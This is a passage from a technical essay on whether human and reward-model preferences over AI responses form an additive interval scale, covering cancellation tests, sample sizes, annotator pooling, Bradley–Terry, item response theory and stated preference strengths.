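One 3 × 3 table that passes double cancellation is thus very weak evidence, since 36 of the 42 possible orders would have passed. Mallows and Vanderbei also prove that when one attribute has only two levels, every order with fixed directions is additive, however many levels the other has. A yes-or-no attribute crossed with a single other attribute can therefore refute additivity only through independence. The 2 × 2 × 2 design needs fewer responses than the 3 × 3 and is much harder to pass by luck. (It says little about the size of any step, because each attribute has only one.)

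In larger tables, double cancellation detects most violations of additivity. Of the 17,364 non-additive orders of a 4 × 4 table, 16,432 violate double cancellation in at least one 3 × 3 subtable, but the other 932 satisfy it in all of them. Mallows and Vanderbei found these 932 with linear programming, which checks the whole order at once.

There is also a general condition, which *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement* (2023) states for two attributes. An order is additive exactly when it contains no list of preferences in which every attribute level appears as often among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones. The violation in the table of summaries is such a list. Across its three pairs, the preferred responses have 15, 12 and 10 points right and 300, 400 and 220 words, and so do the rejected ones. The paper calls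 it a longstanding open problem to find the simplest set of such conditions that would catch every non-additive order. This matters little in practice, because linear programming can test for additivity without such a set.

A pass is also weaker evidence if one attribute dominates. If raters always prefer the more correct summary, whatever its length, double cancellation can't fail. The researcher should use a pilot study to find levels at which the trade-offs are close, though close trade-offs also take the most judgments to settle.

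### How many judgments a test needs

A rater who slightly prefers one summary won't choose it every time, and two raters may disagree. The next table shows how many independent judgments are needed for each pair to tell a preference from an even split, with 80% power (the chance of detecting a preference that exists) and the usual 5% significance level. The last column gives the total for the 21 pairs of the 3 × 3 test.

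| Share choosing the preferred response | Log odds | Judgments per pair | Judgments for 21 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | about 780 | about 16,400 |
| 60% | 0.41 | about 190 | about 4,100 |
| 70% | 0.85 | about 47 | about 1,000 |
| 80% | 1.39 | about 20 | about 400 |

Preferences near the top of this table are common. Fradkin and colleagues' estimates give a 57% preference for a perfect accuracy score over a 7, and distinguishing that from an even split would take about 400 judgments. HelpSteer2 had three to five annotators compare each pair.

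With too few judgments, additive preferences will often look as if they violate independence. Suppose 21 people compare a longer and a shorter response in each of two pairs, one where both responses are right and one where both are wrong, and that people choose the longer response 55% of the time in either case. The majority will favour the shorter response 32% of the time on each pair, so the two majorities will disagree 44% of the time. Establishing a real reversal takes more data than establishing one preference, because both preferences must be detected. If 60% prefer the longer right answer and 60% prefer the shorter wrong one, it takes about 250 judgments per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting both.

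A reward model avoids some of these problems because it gives the same response the same score every time and its rewards are always transitive. The uncertainty comes from wording. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model scores an answer about Schrödinger's cat 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. That difference is enough to rank the two answers, but a harmless rewording might reverse the order, so a test of a reward model needs many wordings and many prompts.

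### Statistical tests that allow for noise

The independence conditions apply to a fixed preference order, but the data are choice percentages. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (Heck and Davis-Stober, 2018) describes two ways to connect them. The first assumes that a rater has one stable order and sometimes answers wrongly. The researcher looks for an additive order that predicts the more frequent choice in every pair, and may also limit the error rate to, for example, 20%. The second assumes that answers are free of error but preferences vary between occasions or people. The researcher then tests whether a mixture of additive orders could produce the observed percentages.

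These views can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Say each of the three choices in the summaries example gets 55% of the votes. If raters share one stable order and make errors, that order violates double cancellation, but a mixture of additive orders can also produce these percentages. An additive rater agrees with one or two of the three choices, so in any mixture the three percentages must add up to between 100% and 200%, and here they add up to 165%. Under the mixture view, double cancellation fails only if the total is outside this range, for example if each choice gets 70% (210% in total).

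Asking the same rater the same question twice helps separate errors from changes of preference. *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models* (Lee, 2018) analyses models that make this separation for choices between gambles. If a rater with a stable preference answers wrongly 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, the two answers will disagree 18% of the time. A long gap between repetitions is important because a rater who remembers the first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

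An order-constrained likelihood test compares how well the data fit with and without the independence condition. Suppose raters choose the longer response in 60 of 100 judgments when the answer is right and in 42 of 100 when it is wrong. Independence requires both probabilities to be at least 50% or both to be at most 50%. Imposing this condition changes the best-fitting probabilities from 60% and 42% to 60% and 50%, which makes the data about 3.6 times less likely. The test statistic is twice the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 2.57.

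The p-value is about 0.05, half the value of about 0.11 given by the usual reference distribution, chi-squared with one degree of freedom. Heck and Davis-Stober point out that the standard result applies to equalities, not inequalities. When the true probability for wrong answers is exactly 50%, about half of all samples fall on the side that independence allows, and the statistic for those samples is zero. The reference distribution is much harder to work out for a full set of pairs than for the two probabilities in this example, which is one reason researchers often use Bayesian methods.

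A Bayesian test of the same data can start by treating all values of the two probabilities as equally likely. Half of the possible combinations satisfy independence, so the probability that it holds starts at 50%. After the 200 judgments it is about 8%, which means the odds have fallen by a factor of about 12, called the Bayes factor. *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms* (Karabatsos, 2005) treats a factor of more than 10 against a hypothesis as decisive. The evidence here would therefore count as decisive, although it is borderline by the likelihood test, so it is better to report the percentages as well as the verdict.

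Karabatsos's own method works with whole patterns of answers. For double cancellation, each rater would judge all three pairs, and the researcher would count how many raters gave a pattern that the condition allows. The method then compares hypotheses about the share of such patterns in the population, from at least 99.9% down to at least 50%. If the data rule out every hypothesis except the last, Karabatsos says they "weakly" support the condition. This standard is too low for double cancellation, because someone who answers all three questions by flipping a coin gives an allowed pattern 75% of the time. The share should be well above 75% before it counts in favour of additivity.

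The result can also depend on the prior, the probabilities that the analyst assigns before seeing the data. Karabatsos tested whether people prefer a gamble that is better in one outcome and the same in the other. Of 15 pairs of gambles, none violated this condition under a neutral prior, but three did under a prior that assigned a high probability to people satisfying it.

Education researchers have tried similar methods on test scores, where the two attributes are a student's ability and a question's difficulty. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, estimates the probability of a correct answer for each combination of the two, while requiring the estimates to follow the order that additivity implies. Researchers can then compare the data with these estimates without counting every small reversal as a failure. *Applying Bayesian checks of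 cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* examines how many students such a check needs. It often missed simulated violations with 250 students but worked quite consistently with 1,000. Because the statistic was hard to interpret on its own, the researchers also simulated data from a true interval scale to find out how many apparent violations to expect. A study of responses could do the same by simulating raters with additive preferences and realistic errors.

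### Pooling annotators

Reward models usually learn from the combined choices of many people, whose preferences differ. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter responses. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed response at least once, while 7% asked for a shorter or more concise one. Participants who asked for shorter responses more often gave length less weight in their ratings.

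Pooling raters' choices can create a violation of double cancellation even if each rater's preferences are additive and consistent. For example, three raters could each agree with two of the three choices between summaries and reject the third, with each rater rejecting a different one. Each rater's preferences can still be additive. But every choice wins by two votes to one, so the majority agrees with all three, which no additive order allows.

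Independence is less vulnerable to pooling choices across raters. If every rater satisfies it and answers without error, the same raters choose the longer response whether both responses are right or both are wrong, so the majority choice can't reverse. It can reverse if raters make errors. For example, if half the raters prefer longer responses and half prefer shorter ones, the majority choice can reverse when each group's consistency depends on whether the responses are right or wrong.

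| Share choosing the longer response | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who like length | 90% | 55% |
| Raters who dislike length | 45% | 10% |
| All raters | 67.5% | 32.5% |

Neither group's preference reverses, but the pooled preference does.

Pooling can also hide violations. If 70% of people always prefer the longer response and 30% prefer it only when the answer is right, the longer response wins by 100% to 0% among right answers and by 70% to 30% among wrong ones. The majority preference is the same in both cases, so it satisfies independence, although 30% of people violate it. The violation can still be detected from the 30-point gap between the two percentages. If people report their preferences without error, a gap of that size means that at least 30% of them reverse their preference between right and wrong answers.

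It is therefore best to test each rater separately, or at least groups of raters with similar tastes. Karabatsos models unlike groups separately for this reason, and multiplies their Bayes factors if the groups are independent. But one rater can't judge the same pair hundreds of times, so individual tests can detect only strong preferences. For many purposes, a developer may care about the pooled order instead, since one reward model has to serve everyone. A violation in the pooled order is then a problem for an additive reward model, even if each person's preferences are additive.

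### Why an interaction term is not enough

The easiest analysis is to fit a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward depends on correctness, length and their product. Even if the coefficient on the product, the interaction term, is significantly different from zero, preferences may still be additive, as these invented rewards show.

| | Short | Long | Share choosing the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
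| Right | 1.5 | 3.0 | 82% |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |

Extra length adds 1.5 to the reward of a right answer and 0.5 to that of a wrong one, an interaction of 1.0. At these values, people prefer the longer response 82% of the time when both answers are right and 62% of the time when both are wrong. About 80 judgments on each pair would usually be enough to make that difference statistically significant. Independence still holds, because people prefer the longer response whether the answers are right or wrong, and prefer the right answer at either length. An additive scale therefore exists, such as one where correctness is worth 2 and length is worth 1. The interaction shows only that the log odds of preference are not additive.

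The data refute independence here only if the effect of length has opposite signs for wrong and right answers. In the regression, this effect is the length coefficient for wrong answers, and the length coefficient plus the interaction coefficient for right answers. A researcher should report both effects with their confidence intervals, which must lie on opposite sides of zero.

With three attributes, the researcher has to compare the trade-offs directly, because a trade-off can reverse without a change of sign, as in the earlier example of evidence and tone. One way is to fit a separate reward to each response with the Bradley–Terry model and examine the order of the fitted rewards. This uses the data efficiently, because every comparison helps to estimate the rewards of two responses. But the model assumes transitivity, so the researcher has to test transitivity on the raw choices first.

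Measures of fit and tests of the independence conditions can also lead to different conclusions on real data. In 1983, *Conjoint Analysis* reported an experiment that used both methods to compare additive rules of the form x + y + z with rules of the form x(y + z). The methods gave several conflicting diagnoses.

### What existing data can test

HelpSteer2 has only two responses to each prompt, so it can't be used to test independence for any one prompt. A researcher could instead pool prompts and look at pairs whose responses are equally correct but differ in verbosity. If annotators preferred the more verbose response when correctness was high and the less verbose one when it was low, that would look like a reversal.

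It might instead reflect differences between prompts. Language models may give more wrong answers to mathematics problems than to requests for advice, and people may want short answers to mathematics problems whether they are right or wrong. A pooled test assumes that people value verbosity the same way on every prompt, the kind of assumption ArmoRM's gate was meant to avoid. The Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed have the same limitation.

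RM-Bench is much closer to what a test needs. For each prompt there are three correct and three wrong responses, one of each in a concise style, a detailed style in plain text, and a detailed style with Markdown formatting. This is a 2 × 3 design. The benchmark has 1,381 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. (This counts 183 chat prompts, as in the paper's text. One of its tables lists 129, but the published chat percentages fit only 183.)

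Anyone with access to a reward model can score the six responses to each RM-Bench prompt and check independence. A random order of six responses passes one time in 12. Because correctness has only two levels, every order without ties that passes is additive, so RM-Bench can't be used to test double cancellation. It also can't be used to test human preferences, because human annotators or automatic checks established which responses were correct, but nobody recorded which style people preferred.

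The published results aren't detailed enough to replace this test. Liu and colleagues report how often a model scores a correct response above a wrong one. They call this normal accuracy when both have the same style, easy accuracy when the correct one has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy when the wrong one does. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on chat prompts, the figures are 80.0%, 94.7% and 33.9%. The low hard accuracy shows that style often outweighs correctness, but a model that is additive on every prompt could produce all three figures.

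| Share of prompts | Order of the six responses |
|---|---|
| 34% | Every correct response beats every wrong one |
| 46% | The more elaborate style wins, and the correct response wins if the styles are equal |
| 15% | The more elaborate style wins, and the wrong response wins if the styles are equal |
| 5% | Every wrong response beats every correct one |

The correct response wins at equal style on 34% + 46% = 80% of prompts, and the other two figures follow in the same way. But the figures are equally compatible with frequent violations of independence for correctness, because the model could prefer the correct response in two styles and the wrong one in the third on up to 60% of the prompts. The averages also leave out all comparisons between two correct or two wrong responses, which are needed to show whether the style preference reverses.

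Even with the individual scores, some apparent violations would come from the responses themselves. GPT-4o wrote the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones. In the chat set, the detailed plain-text responses average 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) when correct and 406 when wrong, so "detailed" isn't quite the same level in both rows. The problem is worse for harmful requests, because a detailed refusal, the correct response, has a different kind of detail from dangerous instructions, such as how to rob a bank. The mathematics and code prompts suit the test better because the correct and wrong responses in each style have nearly the same average length.

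The three styles vary length and Markdown but leave out a concise response with Markdown. Adding this version for both the correct and the wrong answer would give eight responses in a 2 × 2 × 2 design. This would make joint independence testable, and only a quarter of the orders with fixed directions would pass. It seems the easiest way to get a demanding test of reward models from existing data, though very short answers may contain little to format.

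### Which results would settle the question

One well-established violation is enough to refute additivity over a given set of attributes. To confirm additivity, the data must pass many tests that they could easily have failed. Even then, solvability remains untested, because it is an assumption about levels that the researcher hasn't tried. The table lists the main patterns a study could find.

| Result | Conclusion about additivity |
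|---|---|
| Individual raters prefer the longer right answer and the shorter wrong one, consistently and across rewordings | Refuted for these raters and attributes |
| Independence holds, but individual raters consistently agree with all three choices that double cancellation forbids together | Refuted for these raters and attributes |
| Only the pooled majority violates double cancellation, and the three percentages add up to less than 200% | Refuted for the majority's order if the majorities are well established, open for individuals |
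| An interaction term is significant, but no preference or trade-off reverses | Open, although log odds are not an additive scale |
| The deciding choices are close to 50% | Open until there are more judgments |
| One 3 × 3 table passes, or one attribute dominates every trade-off | Open, because most orders would have passed |
| Raters pass on many prompts, in 4 × 4 or 2 × 2 × 2 designs with close but well-measured trade-offs | Supported for people, within the range of levels tested |
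| People pass, but the reward model violates independence on the same responses | Supported for people, but premise 5 fails for this model |
| The reward model passes, and nobody has tested people | Supported for the model's order, open for people |

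## Other sources of an interval scale, and whether they agree

In the best case, a study finds that people's preferences pass demanding tests of additivity, and the attribute levels are rich enough for trade-offs to fix the values up to a choice of zero and unit. Equal differences in value then mean only that each difference makes up for the same loss on another attribute. Developers who average rewards need more than that, and other ways of measuring preference may give them a different scale.

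### Adding or multiplying

The rater's answers about summaries gave 10, 12, 15 and 19 correct points the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. We can also raise 2 to the power of each value, so that the four levels of correctness become 1, 2, 4 and 8, do the same for concision, and multiply a summary's two values instead of adding them. The products rank summaries in the same order as the sums, because 2^(v + u) = 2^v × 2^u, where v and u are the original values for correctness and concision. On the additive scale, going from 10 to 12 points adds as much as going from 12 to 15. On the multiplicative scale, the first step adds 1 and the second adds 2, though each doubles the value. The equality of the two steps looks like a convention, because no choice between summaries could be evidence for one scale over the other.

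The usual reply is that once we require values to add, we can change only the zeros and the unit. The same is true of length. We could assign each rod the exponential of its usual length and multiply these numbers when we lay rods end to end, but nobody concludes from this that differences in length are meaningless.

The reply works for trade-offs, because in either notation the rater accepts the same cut of 100 words as a match for going from 10 to 12 points and for going from 12 to 15. It works less well for averages. Suppose one language model always writes summaries with an additive total of 1, and another writes summaries with totals of 0 and 2 equally often. Both average 1 on the additive scale, but on the multiplicative scale the first averages 2 and the second 2.5. The developer could restore the tie by averaging logarithms, just as a physicist who switched to exponentials of length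 would rewrite every law that involves length. But deciding which average to take requires evidence other than preferences between single summaries.

### Strength of preference

In 1979 the decision theorists James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin distinguished a value function that orders options from one that also orders strengths of preference. With the second kind, which they called measurable, replacing x by w is a greater improvement than replacing z by y exactly when

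v(w) − v(x) > v(y) − v(z).

Choices between summaries are evidence only of how they rank. To find a measurable value function, a researcher has to ask which of two improvements is greater.

An additive value function need not be measurable. If people's strengths of preference have a scale, it orders the summaries the same way as the additive total, so it equals f(total) for some increasing function f. The two scales agree on intervals only if f is a straight line. An extra condition, difference independence, guarantees this. It requires that the strength of preference between two responses that differ on one attribute not depend on their shared levels on the other attributes. For example, going from 10 to 12 correct points would have to improve a 400-word summary as much as a 220-word one, whereas preferential independence requires only that it improve both.

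That one step shows why the condition makes f linear. The step takes the total from 0 to 1 at 400 words, from 1 to 2 at 300 words, and from 2 to 3 at 220 words. If the improvement is equally strong each time, f rises by the same amount over each unit, and the same argument with smaller steps covers the points in between. If people instead found each improvement twice as strong as the one before, the multiplicative scale would measure strength. So once we allow judgements of strength, the choice between adding and multiplying is no longer a convention.

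Difference independence could plausibly fail for responses. For example, a clear layout may improve a right answer a great deal but a wrong one only slightly. Preferences would still be additive, but the additive values would understate the improvement to the right answer. Some economists would reject the question of which improvement is larger, because the answer doesn't correspond to any choice between options. Their objection is a reason to look for agreement between several kinds of evidence.

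### Log odds

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of the difference between two responses from how often people choose one over the other. The next table continues the example with invented choice rates for 400-word summaries. Each rate is the share of choices that favour that row's summary over the one in the row above.

| Points right | Value from trade-offs | Multiplicative value | Chosen over the row above | Bradley–Terry score |
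|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 67% | 2.08 |
| 19 | 3 | 8 | 60% | 2.48 |

All three scales give the same order. The steps from trade-offs are equal, while the first Bradley–Terry step is 3.4 times the last. Plotting one scale against another shows whether they agree on intervals. The points rise if the scales agree on order, and lie on a straight line if they also agree on intervals. The line's slope and intercept don't matter because the unit and zero of an interval scale are arbitrary. Here the points form a curve, yet the first and last scales correlate at 0.96, so a correlation is a poor substitute for the plot. The plot needs at least three responses to a prompt, because two points always lie on a line.

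The scales can disagree because choice rates depend on how easily people notice a difference as well as on how much it matters to them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare removing an obvious spelling mistake to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Almost everyone would choose either improvement, so the log odds are about equal, but the medical correction matters more. People may also split evenly between two responses, even though one has a serious flaw, because few of them notice it.

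Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds for a pair as η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference between the rewards a rater would give the two responses after careful thought, β is the attention the pair receives, and η is a bias towards one response, for instance because of its format. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, Bradley–Terry scores are these rewards in another unit. If β varies, the scores may not be a rescaling of the rewards, and choice rates alone can't separate attention from value. If η can take any value for each pair, any set of rewards will fit the data.

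Choice rates can at least show whether Bradley–Terry scores exist. Xing proves that they do if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, and that the scores are then unique up to a constant. For three responses the condition is

log odds(A over B) + log odds(B over C) + log odds(C over A) = 0.

If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each log odds is 1, so scores can fit only if people choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 80% of the time, the log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1 + 1 − 1.39 = 0.61 instead of 0, and no scores fit. The majorities are still transitive, so the responses have a clear order.

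A failure of this kind rules out scores whose differences are log odds, though some other curve linking differences to choice rates might still fit. Xing's main example rules out every such curve. In one version, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. Under any such curve, A would lead B and C by the same amount, so B and C would have equal scores, but people prefer B. If a developer fits the Bradley–Terry model anyway, with equal numbers of votes on each pair, C scores 0, A about 0.98 and B about 1.11, so the model ranks B first even though A wins both of its comparisons.

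Xing ran the cycle test on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), treating language models as the items. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The part of the log odds that no scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The misfit is real but small, since the best scores lose an estimated 0.0013 bits of information per comparison after correcting for noise. For most purposes, they describe these votes well.

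The result is weaker evidence about responses. Xing notes that pooling votes across many prompts and people can produce cycles by itself, and the test can't show that attention is the cause. HelpSteer2 can't fail a cycle test within a prompt, because it has only two responses per prompt and a cycle needs at least three. Passing a cycle test also wouldn't remove the bend in the table. The log odds would have an interval scale, but that scale could still differ from the one that trade-offs determine.

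### Item response theory for rubrics

Rubrics offer another way to get an interval scale from probabilities. Item response theory, developed for educational tests, treats each criterion as a test question and each response as a student. In the version that Yazdani and colleagues adapt, a response of quality z satisfies criterion j with a probability that rises with aⱼ(z − bⱼ). The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which the probability is one half, and the discrimination aⱼ controls how steeply it rises. The model assumes that all the criteria reflect one quality and that, given that quality, the verdicts on different criteria are independent.

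With a logistic link, the probability is σ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Yazdani and colleagues also assume, before seeing any verdicts, that quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². The most probable quality is then the z that solves

a₁c₁ + … + aₖcₖ = a₁σ(a₁(z − b₁)) + … + aₖσ(aₖ(z − bₖ)) + z/s²,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies criterion j and 0 otherwise. The left side is a weighted total of the verdicts. The right side doesn't contain the verdicts and always increases with z. The estimated quality is therefore an increasing function of the weighted total, the same function for every response to the prompt, but it is not the total itself.

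In one example, three criteria each have a discrimination of 2. Two have a difficulty of 0, the third has a difficulty of 3, and the variance is 4.

| Criteria satisfied | Weighted total | Estimated quality | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.24 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 0.00 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.21 | 2.03 |

The total and the estimated quality put responses in the same order, but going from two satisfied criteria to three raises the estimated quality 1.7 times as much as going from one to two. For three responses that satisfy one, two and three criteria, GRPO's advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 with the total as the reward, and −1.10, −0.21 and 1.32 with the estimated quality. Changing the criteria's difficulties changes the gaps in estimated quality but not the order. A response that satisfies two criteria gets the same estimate whichever two they are,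 even if one is the hard one.

Yazdani and colleagues chose a Gaussian link for their reward instead, partly so that difficulty could affect the order. This choice conflicts with preferential independence. For example, two responses might have the same verdicts on all but two criteria, one easy and one hard, with equal discriminations. The first response satisfies only the easy criterion, and the second satisfies only the hard one. If both do well on the rest of the rubric, the model ranks the first higher, because failing an easy criterion is strong evidence against an otherwise good response. If both do badly, it ranks the second higher, because passing a hard criterion is strong evidence in its favour. When the rest of the rubric can move the estimate far enough to reverse the preference in this way, no weighted sum of the verdicts can reproduce the order.

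Training Qwen3.5-4B on this reward instead of the weighted sum increased the share of criteria its responses satisfied by 1.7 percentage points, averaged over four datasets. Each condition had one training run. The gain supports the method as a training signal, but the unit of z comes from how pass rates change with quality. A trivial detail that language models usually omit will have a high difficulty, even if users care little about it. The theory gives no reason to expect a scale that treats criteria as evidence of quality to agree with one that treats them as things people value.

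### Ratings and parallel curves

The psychologist Norman Anderson took ratings at face value and looked for a pattern that would justify doing so. In his method, functional measurement, people rate every combination in a crossed design, and the researcher plots the ratings as Birnbaum recommended. If people add their impressions of the attributes, and their ratings are a straight-line function of the sum, the curves must be parallel. For example, cutting a summary from 400 to 300 words must raise its rating by the same amount whether it gets 10 points right or 15.

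Anderson regarded parallel curves as support for both assumptions, but the two can fail in ways that cancel out. For example, people might multiply their impressions and then report something like the logarithm of the product, which would also give parallel curves. An average with fixed weights gives parallel curves too. If the curves aren't parallel, either assumption could be wrong. Ratings near the end of a scale are especially hard to interpret, because a summary that already gets the top mark can't get a higher one for being shorter. The curves will therefore converge at the top even if impressions add.

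Ratings that produce parallel curves are an additive representation of their own order. If that order matches people's choices and the levels are rich enough, the ratings must fall on a straight line when plotted against the values derived from trade-offs. This holds regardless of how raters arrive at their ratings. But parallel curves can't show that either scale measures strength of preference.

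Regression reward models get the spacing of their outputs from the ratings they are trained on, so this would be a natural test of those ratings. HelpSteer2 doesn't have the crossed design the test needs.

### Asking how much better

The most direct way to get an interval scale is to ask people how strongly they prefer one response to another. HelpSteer2-Preference codes "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3, with the sign showing which response is preferred. Treating these numbers as an interval scale assumes that "better" lies halfway between the other two.

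Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness marks. This is weak evidence for a shared interval scale, because the relationship could still be noticeably curved and the researchers chose the evenly spaced numbers on both scales. A difference of one mark accompanied 58.0% of slight preferences, and a difference of three or four accompanied 93.4% of strong ones. But individual annotators agreed only moderately about the direction and strength of preferences, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 before the team removed outlying answers.

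The team then compared two ways of training on the strengths. Here d is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and m is the stated strength. The margin loss is −log σ(d − m), which treats m as a distance on the reward scale. The weighted loss is −m log σ(d), which uses m only as a weight, so a "much better" pair counts three times. The difference matters when a model has the order right but the gap too small. For d = 1 and m = 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94.

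| Training loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, starting from a helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Strength as a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Strength as a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

In models trained from scratch, using strength as a distance did no better than ignoring it. We would expect this if 1, 2 and 3 were poor distances in units of log odds. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the margin can push a model away from correct predictions. But the gap is 1.2 points, and the team chose each model's learning rate and checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark.

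The result looks less secure when repeated with smaller models. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets. On RewardBench, the weighted loss did better in five of the six comparisons, sometimes by a lot (0.800 against 0.749 for Mistral on HelpSteer2), but it did worse for Llama on HelpSteer2 (0.757 against 0.802). On RM-Bench, the margin loss did better in four of the six. Which loss is better seems to depend on the model and the benchmark, so neither set of results is much evidence about how people space their answers.

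Afsharrad and colleagues' own method treats the stated strengths as ordered categories and learns the thresholds between them along with the rewards, rather than fixing the spacing. "Slightly better" might then cover a narrower range of reward differences than "better". In three of the six settings, the version with symmetric thresholds had the highest RewardBench average of the six methods they compared. It also predicted the stated strength to within one level for 72.5% of 448 test pairs.

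They also fitted thresholds to models already trained with the older losses. The best of these predicted preference strength to within one level on only 48.7% of the test pairs. Thresholds can be fitted to any increasing relation between reward differences and stated strength, so nonlinearity can't explain the low figure. Overfitting explains part of it, since the same model reached 77.8% on its training data. Even so, reward differences learned in this way are a poor guide to how strongly annotators say they prefer one response over another in new pairs.

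Benchmark accuracy can hardly settle whether "better" lies halfway between its neighbouring strength labels, because accuracy may barely change when the labels do. When Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved strength labels up or down by one level, their method's RewardBench average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they moved every label, compared with 0.843 for clean labels.

### Gambles and prices

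A language model that samples its responses is in effect a gamble over responses for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum use this to apply a classical theorem to a developer's preferences over models. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and they must satisfy an independence condition: if the developer prefers one model to another, mixing both with the same third model in the same proportions must not change that preference. If these conditions hold, there is a reward whose average ranks the models in order of preference. This reward is unique except for the choice of a zero for each prompt and a single unit shared by all prompts.

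This route directly supports averaging, and it supplies the common unit across prompts that additivity within each prompt can't. It could also settle whether to use the additive or the multiplicative scale for training. Someone could be offered a choice between a model whose summaries always total 1 and a model whose summaries total 0 or 2 equally often. If they are indifferent, the additive values are the ones to average, at least over this range. If they prefer the model that always totals 1, the scale from gambles curves in the opposite direction from the multiplicative scale. This is hard to do in practice because people would need a long time to compare whole models, and choices about gambles often violate the conditions this method requires.

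Whitfill and Slocum also prove that a developer can't always find the best model from choices between responses to the same prompt. For example, one model may be better on a medical question and another on a question of style. Two developers may agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their data are identical, so any training method gives them the same model, even though it is the wrong model for one of them.

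Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Treating the answers as differences in value assumes that value is quasi-linear in money, meaning a dollar is worth the same whatever response it buys. Five labellers stated amounts for more than 25,000 response pairs, without actually paying them. The researchers then divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put the labellers on a common scale.

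The best evidence comes from a small experiment with two models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers chose between the responses to each prompt, stated an amount for each, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on the choices alone. The amounts evidently contain information about relative importance that the choices lack, and combining them across prompts works fairly well. However, the same people judged the individual prompts and the models overall, so a wish to be consistent may have increased the agreement.

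Other results are weaker. A Mistral-7B model trained on the amounts won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, while one trained on the choices won 3.8%, a difference of about ten prompts. Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts are more tightly concentrated than a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This inference seems mistaken, because the logistic distribution in that model describes the noise in choices between two given responses. The true differences between many pairs of responses can have any distribution.

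Developers might ask a language model for the prices instead of asking people. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such prices fit any single scale. They gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked for the most the user would pay for an item, and for how much one offer's price would have to change to make the user indifferent between two offers. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $300 for a flight that costs $220 and at most $400 for one that costs $360. The first flight leaves the user $80 ahead and the second $40 ahead, so the model should also answer that the second must become $40 cheaper for the user to be indifferent between them.

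The study covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of preferences for each, and asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. The test allowed each item any value, so a wrong rule for combining attributes couldn't cause a failure. Five of the six models were inconsistent in all nine groups of questions, and Qwen 3.6 27B was inconsistent in four. Even with the best-fitting values, the error averaged 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The direct answer about a pair of offers differed significantly from the difference between their single prices in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, and the two methods favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons.

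An error of a few percent may be tolerable, but the hotel figures are too large to ignore. The failure is also mostly in the size of the differences rather than the order of the offers. A model's answers can rank offers consistently and still give differences that don't add up, just as choice rates can have transitive majorities and fail the cycle test. Ford and colleagues didn't ask about responses to prompts, so the figures may not carry over to rubric judges. They also collected no human answers for comparison, and people's stated prices also depend on how the question is framed. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers priced the difference between two responses. The corresponding test would ask them to price three or more responses to one prompt in several ways and check whether the amounts agree.
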